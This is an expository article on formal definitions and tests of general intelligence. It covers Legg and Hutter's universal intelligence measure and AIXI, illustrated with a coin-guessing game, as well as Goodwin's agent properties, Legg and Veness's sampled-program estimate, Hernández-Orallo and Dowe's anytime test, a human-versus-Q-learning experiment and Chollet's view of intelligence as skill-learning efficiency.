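# Formal definitions of general intelligence and how they are measured

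## From informal descriptions of intelligence to measurements

General intelligence, in ordinary speech, is competence that carries over from one kind of problem to many others. A formal definition specifies mathematically what counts as an agent, what counts as a task, and how an agent's results on many tasks combine into a score. AI researchers want such definitions mainly to compare things as different as a chess program, a chatbot and a dog. IQ tests are not much help with this because an IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. Some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude, as Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence*, and the population of machines changes as technology advances, so the meaning of a relative score would keep changing.

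### The informal descriptions

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) begins by describing intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Gottfredson drafted the statement for the Wall Street Journal during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and American society, and invited 131 academics who studied intelligence to sign it. Of the 100 who replied by the deadline, 52 signed and 48 declined, seven of them because they thought the statement didn't represent the field. Several later items concern racial differences in IQ. Mainstream science now rejects the suggestion that genes partly explain these differences, but AI researchers still quote the statement's definition of intelligence.

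*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions from dictionaries, organisations, psychologists and AI researchers. Their wording varies widely. For example, the psychologist E. G. Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and H. Woodrow defined it as the capacity to acquire capacity. Legg and Hutter nevertheless found recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They summarised these features as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

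Some form of the word "adapt" occurs in about a dozen of the 71 entries, "memory" in four and "plan" in three. The compressed sentence is therefore a fair summary of what the definitions share, but it leaves out memory and planning, which most people would expect of an intelligent agent. Legg and Hutter argued that these capacities are already implicit in the sentence, because an agent that could not plan or learn from experience would cope with fewer environments. On their view, intelligence is the effect of whichever capacities an agent happens to have, including some that humans may lack. This view is attractive because nobody has to list the capacities, but it assumes that having more of a capacity leads to better performance, and somebody has to check that for each one.

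### Generality, adaptability, long-term memory and planning

Generality is competence across many kinds of task. Legg and Hutter observed that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until engineers reworked it. The simplest way to make this precise is to count tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports a definition of this kind, in which generality is the range of tasks where a system reaches a target level of performance. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) instead treats generality as a composite of breadth, adaptation, transfer between tasks, robustness and limits on resources, which is closer to ordinary usage but harder to express as one number.

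Adaptability is how quickly, and with how few resources, an agent becomes competent at something new or changed. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) distinguishes two levels of it. An agent can adjust its actions to the current state of its surroundings, as a self-driving car does when it selects a route. It can also keep learning so that it still performs well when the surroundings themselves change. Speed matters a great deal. Legg and Hutter noted that an agent that does a difficult thing at once may only be drawing on experience, while one that does it eventually may only have been willing to try a vast number of possible solutions. They wanted to capture an ability between those extremes.

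Long-term memory means keeping information from experience and using it much later, when it is no longer observable. For example, someone who hides a key in spring needs long-term memory to find it in autumn, unless they can follow a note pinned to the door. Planning means choosing actions by first working out and comparing their likely consequences. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a related contrast in the older AI literature between deliberative agents, which reason with an internal representation of the world, and reactive agents, which have only rules that tie a response to a stimulus. A chess player who looks ahead and one who has memorised the right reply to every position could make identical moves, and researchers disagree about whether planning is a matter of behaviour at all.

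### Agents, environments and a coin game

Lassiter and Bent find no standard definition of "agent" in current use. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. The mathematical literature uses a much less demanding definition, in which an agent is any rule that takes what has happened so far and gives the next action, possibly at random.

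Legg and Hutter explain the set-up with what they call the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins, which makes one dollar. A wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The environment is everything that produces, tosses and pays out the coins. After each toss it returns an observation (the number of heads) and a reward (one dollar or nothing). The record of all this is the history,

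$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \dots$$

where $o$, $r$ and $a$ stand for observations, rewards and actions. The agent, written $\pi$, gives a probability $\pi(a_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \dots o_k r_k)$ to each action it might take next. The environment, written $\mu$, does the same for the next observation and reward. Nothing restricts what goes on inside either of them, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

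Legg and Hutter use reward in place of the instructions a human test-taker would receive, because they could not assume that every agent understands language. Animal trainers have the same difficulty and use food as the reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that when reward is the only guide, a poor result may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it was slow to find out what the task was.

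An agent's value in an environment is its expected total reward. Two fair coins show one head half the time, no heads a quarter of the time, and two heads a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore has a value of 50 dollars over a hundred rounds, the highest possible. An agent that guesses at random is right a third of the time, so its value is 33.33 dollars. Regret is the difference between the best possible value in an environment and the agent's value. It is zero for the agent that always guesses 1 and 16.67 dollars for the agent that guesses at random.

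Now suppose that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up 81% of the time, one head 18% and none 1%. The best strategy is to guess 2 every time, and the fixed guesser does worse than chance. A third agent, the counter, guesses 1 for ten rounds while it keeps a tally, and switches to 2 if heads clearly dominate. Ignoring the small chance that ten rounds mislead it, the results over a hundred rounds, in dollars, come out like this:

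| Agent | Value, fair coins | Regret, fair coins | Value, biased coins | Regret, biased coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guesser (always 1) | 50.00 | 0 | 18.00 | 63.00 |
| Random guesser | 33.33 | 16.67 | 33.33 | 47.67 |
| Counter | 50.00 | 0 | 74.70 | 6.30 |

The counter needs its tally because it cannot observe the bias, and a toss of two heads could come from either fair or biased coins. This is an example of partial observability, where the current observation does not reveal everything that matters about the environment's state and the agent has to infer the rest from the history.

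Value also depends on how long one waits. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with an explorer that averages 0.2 for eighty rounds and then earns 1.0 for ever. After a hundred rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer draws level at round 640 and stays ahead from then on. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, multiplying the reward in round $i$ by $\gamma^i$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. But somebody has to pick $\gamma$, and a choice of 0.95 amounts to looking about twenty rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter preferred to admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which leaves the value as a plain expected sum:

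$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The preference for early or late rewards remains, but it is now built into how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

### Definitions, measures and tests

People use "definition", "measure" and "test" of intelligence almost interchangeably, which causes some disagreements. A definition specifies what intelligence is, even if no one could work out how much of it a given agent has. A measure, in the strict sense, assigns each agent a number by a rule that a computer could in principle carry out. A test is a procedure that people can run in practice.

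One could define skill at the Two Coins Game as earning close to the best possible amount whatever the bias of the coins, over any number of rounds. A measure of that skill could be an agent's value in a hundred-round game, averaged over the biases 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. Each value is a finite sum, though computing it naively involves about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible sequences of tosses. A test would have the agent play the game. In a ten-round game with fair coins, the fixed guesser should win 5 dollars on average and the random guesser 3.33, each with a standard deviation of about 1.50, so a test that short will often rank them in the wrong order even though the definition and the measure do not.

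Legg and Hutter offered their own formula as a definition of intelligence, though they also call it a measure in a looser sense. It sums an agent's value over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. No computer can evaluate it exactly, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still identifies this as the central difficulty. Legg and Hutter defended their choice by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check this in full, so in practice they run a battery of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes. By this reasoning, the definition of intelligence should be as clean as possible, and the tests should approximate it as closely as they can.

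In Gottfredson's statement, the 52 signatories said that intelligence is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts", and in the next item they said that intelligence tests measure it well. These claims can both be true of humans, because a person who does well on the puzzles has more than a set of puzzle-solving tricks, but a machine might have nothing else. Legg and Hutter describe a machine that combines separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

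### An early translation

Fourteen years before Legg and Hutter's paper, robot builders were calling their machines "capable" or "reactive" without agreeing on what those words meant. In *Formalizing Properties of Agents* (1993), Goodwin, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave nine such words formal definitions in Z, a notation for specifying software.

His scheme starts with a definition of success. A task comes with a set of acceptable courses of events, and an agent is successful if, from every permitted starting condition, what happens in the world matches one of them. Only outward behaviour counts, so "Go outside and find out whether it is raining" is not a proper task, because an observer who watches the agent get wet still cannot tell what it believes. "Go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining" is a proper task. An agent is capable if some successful agent has the same effectors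 (such as arms or wheels), and perceptive if some successful agent has the same effectors and sensors. It is reflexive if an agent with a single internal state, and therefore no memory, could behave identically. A machine that stores a great deal is still reflexive if it could behave the same way without memory.

Goodwin's other words apply to agents that have a model of the world, and he defined them by the agent's internal properties. An agent is predictive if its model correctly predicts the results of its commands, and interpretive if it correctly models its own sensors. It is rational if it replaces its plan only with one that it predicts will succeed from at least every starting condition where the old one would. An agent with all three properties is sound. A sound agent can still fail, for example because it has the wrong arms for the job or takes too long to find a plan that works.

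Informally, a "reactive" agent is one that responds quickly enough to events. But for a task that an agent either achieves or does not, responding quickly enough is just part of succeeding, so Goodwin gave "reactive" and "successful" the same definition. He could distinguish them only by grading outcomes on a scale and asking how fast an agent accumulates credit. He did not define learning. His definitions of the model-based properties assume that the agent never revises its model, and he saw that a definition of learning would have to deal with how practice on one task improves performance on related ones.

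### Judging a translation

No one can prove that a formal definition of an everyday word is the true one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes this point from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that one should ask only whether the new definition is satisfactory. Carnap's criteria were similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity. The new definition may differ somewhat from the old concept. For example, the word "fish" became more useful after zoologists stopped applying it to whales.

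A measure is similar to the informal property if it gives different scores to agents that differ in that property, and only to those agents. It can fail this fairly strict test by giving the same score to agents that differ in the property, or by giving different scores to agents that are alike in it but differ in some other way.

A school exam can mismeasure understanding in two ways. If a physics teacher reuses last year's paper, a student who has memorised the model answers gets the same mark as one who understands the mechanics. Two students who understand the mechanics equally well can also get different marks because one of them is reading the questions in a second language. New questions would expose the memoriser but wouldn't remove the language barrier. Legg and Hutter similarly complain that standard intelligence tests can class a quick learner as unintelligent because they lack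 schooling. They were drawn to "dynamic" tests, in which the tester gives feedback after every problem and the person has to adapt to it.

The coin game has the same faults. On fair coins alone, the fixed guesser and the counter both score 50, though only the counter adapts. Their scores differ on biased coins. But suppose a second counter changes its guess just as quickly and differs only in starting with a guess of 2. It scores 81 on biased coins, compared with the first counter's 74.70, and 47.50 on fair coins, compared with 50. The two counters are equally adaptable, and which one scores higher overall depends on how much weight the examiner gives each kind of coin.

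## Intelligence as average reward over all computable environments

The weight the examiner gives to biased coins determines which of the two counters scores higher in the coin game. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that doesn't leave this choice to an examiner. They proposed including every environment a computer could in principle simulate and giving simpler environments more weight. They call an agent's weighted total score its universal intelligence.

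### Which environments to include

An environment is a rule for producing observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter included only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. They excluded the rest because there are uncountably many possible rules, so most have no finite description, and nobody could run an agent in them. Most also have no structure for an agent to learn.

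A computable environment can still behave randomly. A very short program can calculate that heads has a probability of one half, so the coin game qualifies, even though no program can generate a typical infinite sequence of tosses. Legg and Hutter also argued that the restriction excludes little in practice. No known physical law, including those of quantum mechanics, involves probabilities that a computer couldn't in principle calculate.

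### Why simpler environments have more weight

There are still infinitely many computable environments, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter approached this by considering how an agent chooses between explanations. After a few observations, an agent can usually find many explanations that fit, and it needs a reason to favour one. The usual reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

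Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The obvious way to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is with 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and it gives 58 for $k = 5$. An examiner who accepts only 10 rewards the candidate for choosing the simpler rule.

The simpler rule is sometimes wrong. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes every time. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter held that yes was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. They concluded that a measure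 of intelligence should reward the use of Occam's razor on average, even though it leads to disaster in some environments. Giving simple environments more weight has this effect.

To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x\}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the reference machine, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A typical random string of the same length has very high complexity, because there are far too few short programs to produce all the long strings. All the computable environments can be numbered in a list, and the complexity of an environment is the complexity of its number.

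A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. An environment can have an elaborate structure but give the full reward whatever the agent does, so that even an agent that does nothing gets the maximum score. Legg and Hutter still weighted environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to explanations of an environment, not to strategies for succeeding in it.

An environment $\mu$ has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight. Halving is a natural choice because choosing each bit of a program by coin toss produces any particular $n$-bit program with probability $2^{-n}$. Legg and Hutter chose a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one, so the weights sum to at most 1.

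### The formula, and the limit on reward

Universal intelligence, written $\Upsilon$, is the sum of an agent's values over the set $E$ of admissible environments, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, partly because a single environment with unlimited reward would outweigh all the others and make the sum useless. Since the weights also add up to at most 1, every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

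Discounting later rewards would also keep the totals finite, but it builds in a horizon. Legg and Hutter objected that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They found it more appealing to divide the reward in round $i$ by $i^2$, which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, as people seem to do. The limit on total reward is simpler than either because it needs no time scale.

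Some critics found it unrealistic to assume a limit on how much reward the universe provides. Legg and Hutter replied that reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain of touching something hot, and not something the universe provides. A more accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and the goal system would limit the reward. They combined the goal system with the world for convenience.

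Another objection came from the No Free Lunch theorem, which roughly states that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weights. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights aren't equal. This is correct, but it also shows how much their definition depends on the weights. If they were equal, it would make little sense to call any agent more intelligent than another.

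### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. Agent A is very good in the simplest environment and poor in the others. Agent B is fair in the simplest environment and very good in the others.

| Environment | Weight | Value of A | Contribution to A's score | Value of B | Contribution to B's score |
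|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.6 | 0.1500 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.9 | 0.0563 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.9 | 0.0141 |
| Total | | | 0.239 | | 0.220 |

A has the higher universal intelligence, although B's plain average is twice as high (0.8 against 0.4) and most people would call B the more general agent. Even if B were perfect in both of the more complex environments, its score would rise only to 0.228, which is still below A's.

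A defender of the formula can reply that the example is too small, because there can be many more environments at high complexity than at low complexity. If there were three environments of 6 bits instead of one, and each agent did equally well in all three, B would win by 0.248 to 0.242. So whether breadth beats narrow competence depends on the total weight of the more complex environments, which varies with the reference machine.

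### Agents in order of intelligence

No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, but Legg and Hutter argued that it ranks simple agents sensibly. They began with an agent that acts at random. It gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity.

Deep Blue doesn't score much higher. It plays chess superbly, but chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. The formula therefore gives a specialist in a complex environment much less credit than agent A, which specialises in the simplest one.

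Legg and Hutter's next agent, "basic", keeps a table of the observations it has seen, the actions it took after each one and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter ranked it above both the random agent and Deep Blue because nearly every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture.

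However, the basic agent fails in a very simple environment. Suppose there are two actions, up and down, and in round $k$ the agent receives a reward of $2^{-k}$ if its action differs from its previous one. The agent should alternate, but it can't learn to do so because the observations are always blank and its table doesn't record its previous action. An agent that keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards can discover the pattern. The table can be extended further to cover longer histories.

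A longer history doesn't help in an environment modelled on a playground slide. In round $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb, which gives nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round whatever it does. Sliding down in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k}$. An agent that considers only the next reward will always rest, for a total of 1/16 if it starts in round 1. An agent that climbs at every opportunity gets 1/3. Legg and Hutter's next agent estimates the next two rewards and maximises their sum, so it climbs.

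These comparisons are plausible but not quite proofs. A larger table takes longer to fill. Because an environment's total reward can't exceed 1, the rewards have to shrink over time, and a simpler agent may have collected most of them before the larger table becomes useful. Legg and Hutter claimed only that the richer agent does better in general, and they acknowledged that it is usually difficult to show which of the more complex agents scores higher.

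### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment its weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. As the history $h$ grows, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment would have produced those observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions:

$$w(\mu \mid h) \propto 2^{-K(\mu)} \, \mu(h)$$

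It then considers every way the interaction might continue, uses these updated weights to work out how likely each one is, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

Suppose AIXI is playing the coin game and has only two candidates left, fair coins and coins that each land heads 90% of the time. If the biased environment takes 4 more bits to describe, AIXI starts with odds of 16 to 1 on fair coins and guesses 1. A toss of two heads happens 25% of the time with fair coins and 81% of the time with biased ones, so each double-head toss multiplies the odds on bias by 3.24. After one such toss, the odds on fair coins fall to about 5 to 1. The next toss has a 45% chance of showing one head and a 34% chance of showing two, so AIXI still guesses 1. After two in a row, fair coins are still the likelier explanation, at about 1.5 to 1. But two heads now have a 47% chance and one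 head only 37%, so AIXI switches to 2, whereas the counter waited for ten rounds.

In an earlier paper, Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, showed that the whole sum can be written as the agent's value in a single environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V_\xi^\pi, \qquad \xi = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \mu$$

The mixture $\xi$ behaves roughly as if someone had drawn an environment at random, favouring simple ones, and put the agent in it without saying which one it was. AIXI is by definition the agent that does best in $\xi$, and Legg and Hutter derived their scale from an ordering of agents in Hutter's work on AIXI. AIXI's place at the top therefore follows from how they constructed the scale and isn't separate evidence that the scale measures intelligence.

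Better evidence comes from Hutter, who proved that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in every environment where a general agent can achieve this at all. No general agent can if, for instance, one wrong move ends all chance of reward and nothing indicates which move is wrong. So AIXI, the agent with the highest score, is extremely capable. However, nobody can build it, because it needs the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can compute. Even with those numbers, calculating all possible futures would take far too long.

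Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank on the scale. People should do well in extremely simple environments. But much of the human brain is specialised for information from human sense organs, so Legg and Hutter thought a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

### Intelligence as the effect of capacities

No term in the formula stands for memory, planning or reasoning. Legg and Hutter viewed intelligence as the "effect" of whichever capacities an agent has, and they considered it a strength that their definition doesn't list any.

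The series of agents supports their view. An agent that remembers its last action does better in the alternating environment, and one that looks two steps ahead does better on the slide. Both environments are simple enough to have a noticeable weight, so memory and planning raise the score even though no one decided that they are part of intelligence.

Some researchers, such as Gudwin, think that one has to examine a system's architecture to judge its intelligence. In a well-known argument for this view, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It seems wrong to call this machine intelligent, however well it talks. Legg and Hutter accepted that one could challenge their measure in the same way, but if a machine could solve a huge range of problems in a huge range of environments, they didn't care whether it used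 a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

They gave a similar reply to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a system that answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language. They argued that if understanding measurably affects performance in some well-defined situation, then $\Upsilon$ already reflects it, because $\Upsilon$ covers all such situations. If it doesn't, it has no practical importance for someone who wants to build powerful machines. They said the same about consciousness, creativity and emotion.

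This reply is persuasive if the goal is to compare what agents can achieve, but less so if the goal is to determine whether an agent plans, because two agents that always act the same way get the same score however they choose their actions.

Legg and Hutter also left out computational efficiency, which several other definitions include. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the human. Their measure does depend on how quickly an agent learns from experience, because a slow learner misses rewards, but not on how much computing the agent does between actions.

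### Estimating the score by sampling programs

A test based on this definition has to avoid computing $K$ exactly, because $K$ is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its task requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these run forever, and no general procedure can tell which.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided the problem by never calculating $K$ at all. They wrote programs at random, one symbol at a time, until an end marker came up. Short programs appear more often this way, in just the proportion that the weighting requires. They ran the agent once in the environment that each program produced, and took the plain average of the total rewards:

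$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It differs slightly from the original because every program for an environment adds to the environment's weight, not just the shortest, but it is very fast. An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

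Legg and Veness used BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions, as their reference machine. A BF program moves along a tape of cells, raises or lowers the numbers in them, loops, reads input, and writes output. Legg and Veness put the agent's recent actions on the input tape. They used the first number the program wrote, scaled to between −100 and +100, as the reward, and the next number as the observation. They also added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could be unpredictable.

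Legg and Veness had to make several practical compromises. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a round, though about 90% of programs stayed within this limit. They couldn't check whether a program's total reward would stay below 1, so they used a fixed number of rounds instead. They also randomly reversed the sign of the rewards in half of the environments, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

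They tested six agents:

- Random acts at random.
- Freq works out the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a basic version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) extends this by also passing credit back to earlier steps.
- HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate as well.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI, which learns a predictive model of limited size and plans by simulating possible futures at random.

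Each agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run, was tested on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in exactly the order of this list. Scores were lower in shorter runs because the agents had less time to learn. The order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which scored highest only in the long runs. This gives some practical support to the doubt about larger tables in Legg and Hutter's series of agents, since the agent with the richest model can score worse than simpler ones for many rounds.

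Legg and Veness also varied two settings of MC-AIXI in runs of 50,000 rounds. The first controls how many futures the agent simulates before each action, which is roughly how much it plans. More simulation consistently gave a higher AIQ. The second controls how much recent history the agent's model can use. The gains from increasing it seemed to stop at a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be certain, and longer histories might have helped in longer runs. These experiments are a more direct test of the idea that intelligence is an effect of capacities, because they changed one capacity at a time in the same agent.

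The sampled environments also suggest how much the simplest ones dominate. Of 200,000 usable programs sampled, nearly 40% were at most 10 symbols long, but a significant share were longer than 20. Programs of fewer than 5 symbols produced nothing interesting. By 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers.

Legg and Veness got the same ranking of agents when they used a tape with more or fewer symbols, swapped the reward and the observation, or raised the limit on computing steps. But these are all small changes to a single reference machine, and Legg and Veness described their result as one data point. They had also tuned each learning algorithm's settings on the test itself. Their experiment shows that an ordinary computer can approximate universal intelligence and rank the agents in the order specialists expect, but, as they acknowledged, it can't show that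 this ranking reflects the agents' intelligence.

### A test that can stop at any time

An AIQ run can last 100,000 rounds, which is far too long for a person or a chimpanzee. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) sets out to design an "anytime test" for any biological or artificial system, at any level of intelligence and any speed. The test should adapt to the examinee's level as it runs. The examiner should be able to stop it at any time and get an estimate, which should improve the longer the test runs.

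It grew out of the C-test, in which people continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j. Each series had a calculated complexity (9 for this one) and a single explanation much simpler than the alternatives. People's scores correlated well with their IQ. But in 2003 P. Sanghi and Dowe showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on typical IQ questions, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test covered only part of intelligence. Continuing a series involves prediction but no action, so it doesn't require planning. They therefore adopted Legg and Hutter's interactive environments.

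They replaced $K$ with a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log \text{time}(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x\}$$

Unlike $K$, $Kt$ is computable, because a program that runs for too long can no longer be the minimum. The two measures can differ considerably. A string of a trillion zeros is very simple according to $K$, but printing it takes at least a trillion steps, which adds about 40 bits to $Kt$. Legg and Hutter had suggested the same substitution, which they thought made intuitive sense because few people would call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

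A short test also needs carefully chosen environments. The examiner learns nothing from an environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does, or from one where an early mistake makes every later choice irrelevant. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore required that environments react immediately, discriminate between good and bad agents, and be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. They gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had, which would help an agent like B. They also proposed versions of the test that account for the agent's speed. An agent that needs a year for each move could do badly on these versions, although Legg and Hutter's measure would not penalize it.

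### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, built a simplified version of this test and gave it to 20 people and a Q-learning program. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Their version ignored speed and didn't adapt to the examinee, so it was no longer an anytime test.

Each environment was a set of connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around it, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The examinee moved from cell to cell, trying to collect as much reward as possible. It could see all the cells and both characters, but had to work out which character was which. For the human version the researchers chose neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have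 given people an unfair hint.

Each test had seven environments, ranging from 3 to 9 cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. A full test had 350 steps, or about twenty minutes for a person. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. The researchers generated 20 tests and gave each to one person and to the program.

The program had an average reward of 0.259 and the people 0.237, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.150. The difference was not statistically significant ($F_{1,19} = 0.461$, $p = 0.506$), but with only 20 people this doesn't show that the two were equal. The reported statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.05 in the people's favour to 0.09 in the program's, which rules out a large human advantage on this test.

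The number of cells made no significant difference either. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed and measuring the length of the result. Both the program and the people tended to earn less reward in more complex environments, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.444 for the program and −0.257 for the people. The complexity measure therefore predicted difficulty to some extent, and did so better for the program.

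Insa-Cabrera and colleagues said that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that their results failed to represent the real difference between it and humans. They thought the test was probably not general enough. If they are right, the test gives nearly the same score to agents of very different intelligence. They also suggested that a test could work well among humans and among machines separately and still be useless for placing both on one scale.

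The experiment favoured the Q-learning program in some ways. The researchers had chosen its two main settings from 400 combinations, after trying each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. The people got some instructions and 350 steps. But a longer test might not have helped the people. They found some of the more complex patterns very difficult, and Q-learning usually needs many interactions before it performs at its best, so more time could have increased its lead.

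Legg and Veness thought the problem was the choice of environments. The connections between cells and the patterns of movement were random, and they suspected that algorithms handle this kind of structure better than people do. They also pointed out that the researchers had not sampled the environments from a universal programming language, so they thought the test was a long way from measuring universal intelligence. This criticism is fair, but Legg and Veness themselves could not understand many of the longer BF programs, and it is far from obvious that people would beat Q-learning on those.

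## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Suppose two agents attempt the same task 100 times. The first is right 80% of the time throughout. The second is right 40% of the time for the first 20 trials and 90% for the next 80. Both can expect 80 correct answers, because $0.4 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 80 = 80$. If each correct answer earns the same reward, they have the same value. But only the second agent improved, and some researchers think this ability to improve is the core of intelligence.

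Someone who prefers to measure average reward can reply that universal intelligence also covers environments whose rules change. If the correct answers change after trial 100 and the old ones are then right only 40% of the time, the steady agent gets 40 of the next 100 trials right. The learner drops to 40%, recovers after 20 trials as before, and gets 80 right. Over all 200 trials, the learner now leads 160 to 120.

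This reply is sound but incomplete. If the rules changed every 20 trials, the learner would have no time to benefit from what it had learned, so the value of adaptability depends on how often environments change and how much weight they have. An agent could also score 160 without learning anything if its designer knew both sets of answers and built in a rule for switching between them. No designer could do this for all computable environments, but any test that people can run has a finite number of them, and designers often know roughly what to expect. Adaptability therefore tends to raise average reward, but an agent can also earn a high average reward without it.

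Measuring improvement directly does not easily fix this. If the measure is the number of trials an agent needs before it is right 75% of the time, the learner needs 20 and the steady agent needs none, so the steady agent scores better despite learning nothing. If the measure is final accuracy minus starting accuracy, the learner gains 50 percentage points and the steady agent gains none, but an agent that rises from 0% to 60% would beat both. A better measure has to combine how good the agent becomes with how much it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

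### Why skill is not enough

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. He argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill gained this way is weak evidence of how well the system would handle other tasks.

Like a high IQ score, playing chess well is evidence of general ability in a person, who had to learn the game, but not in a program, whose skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet concluded that skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks.

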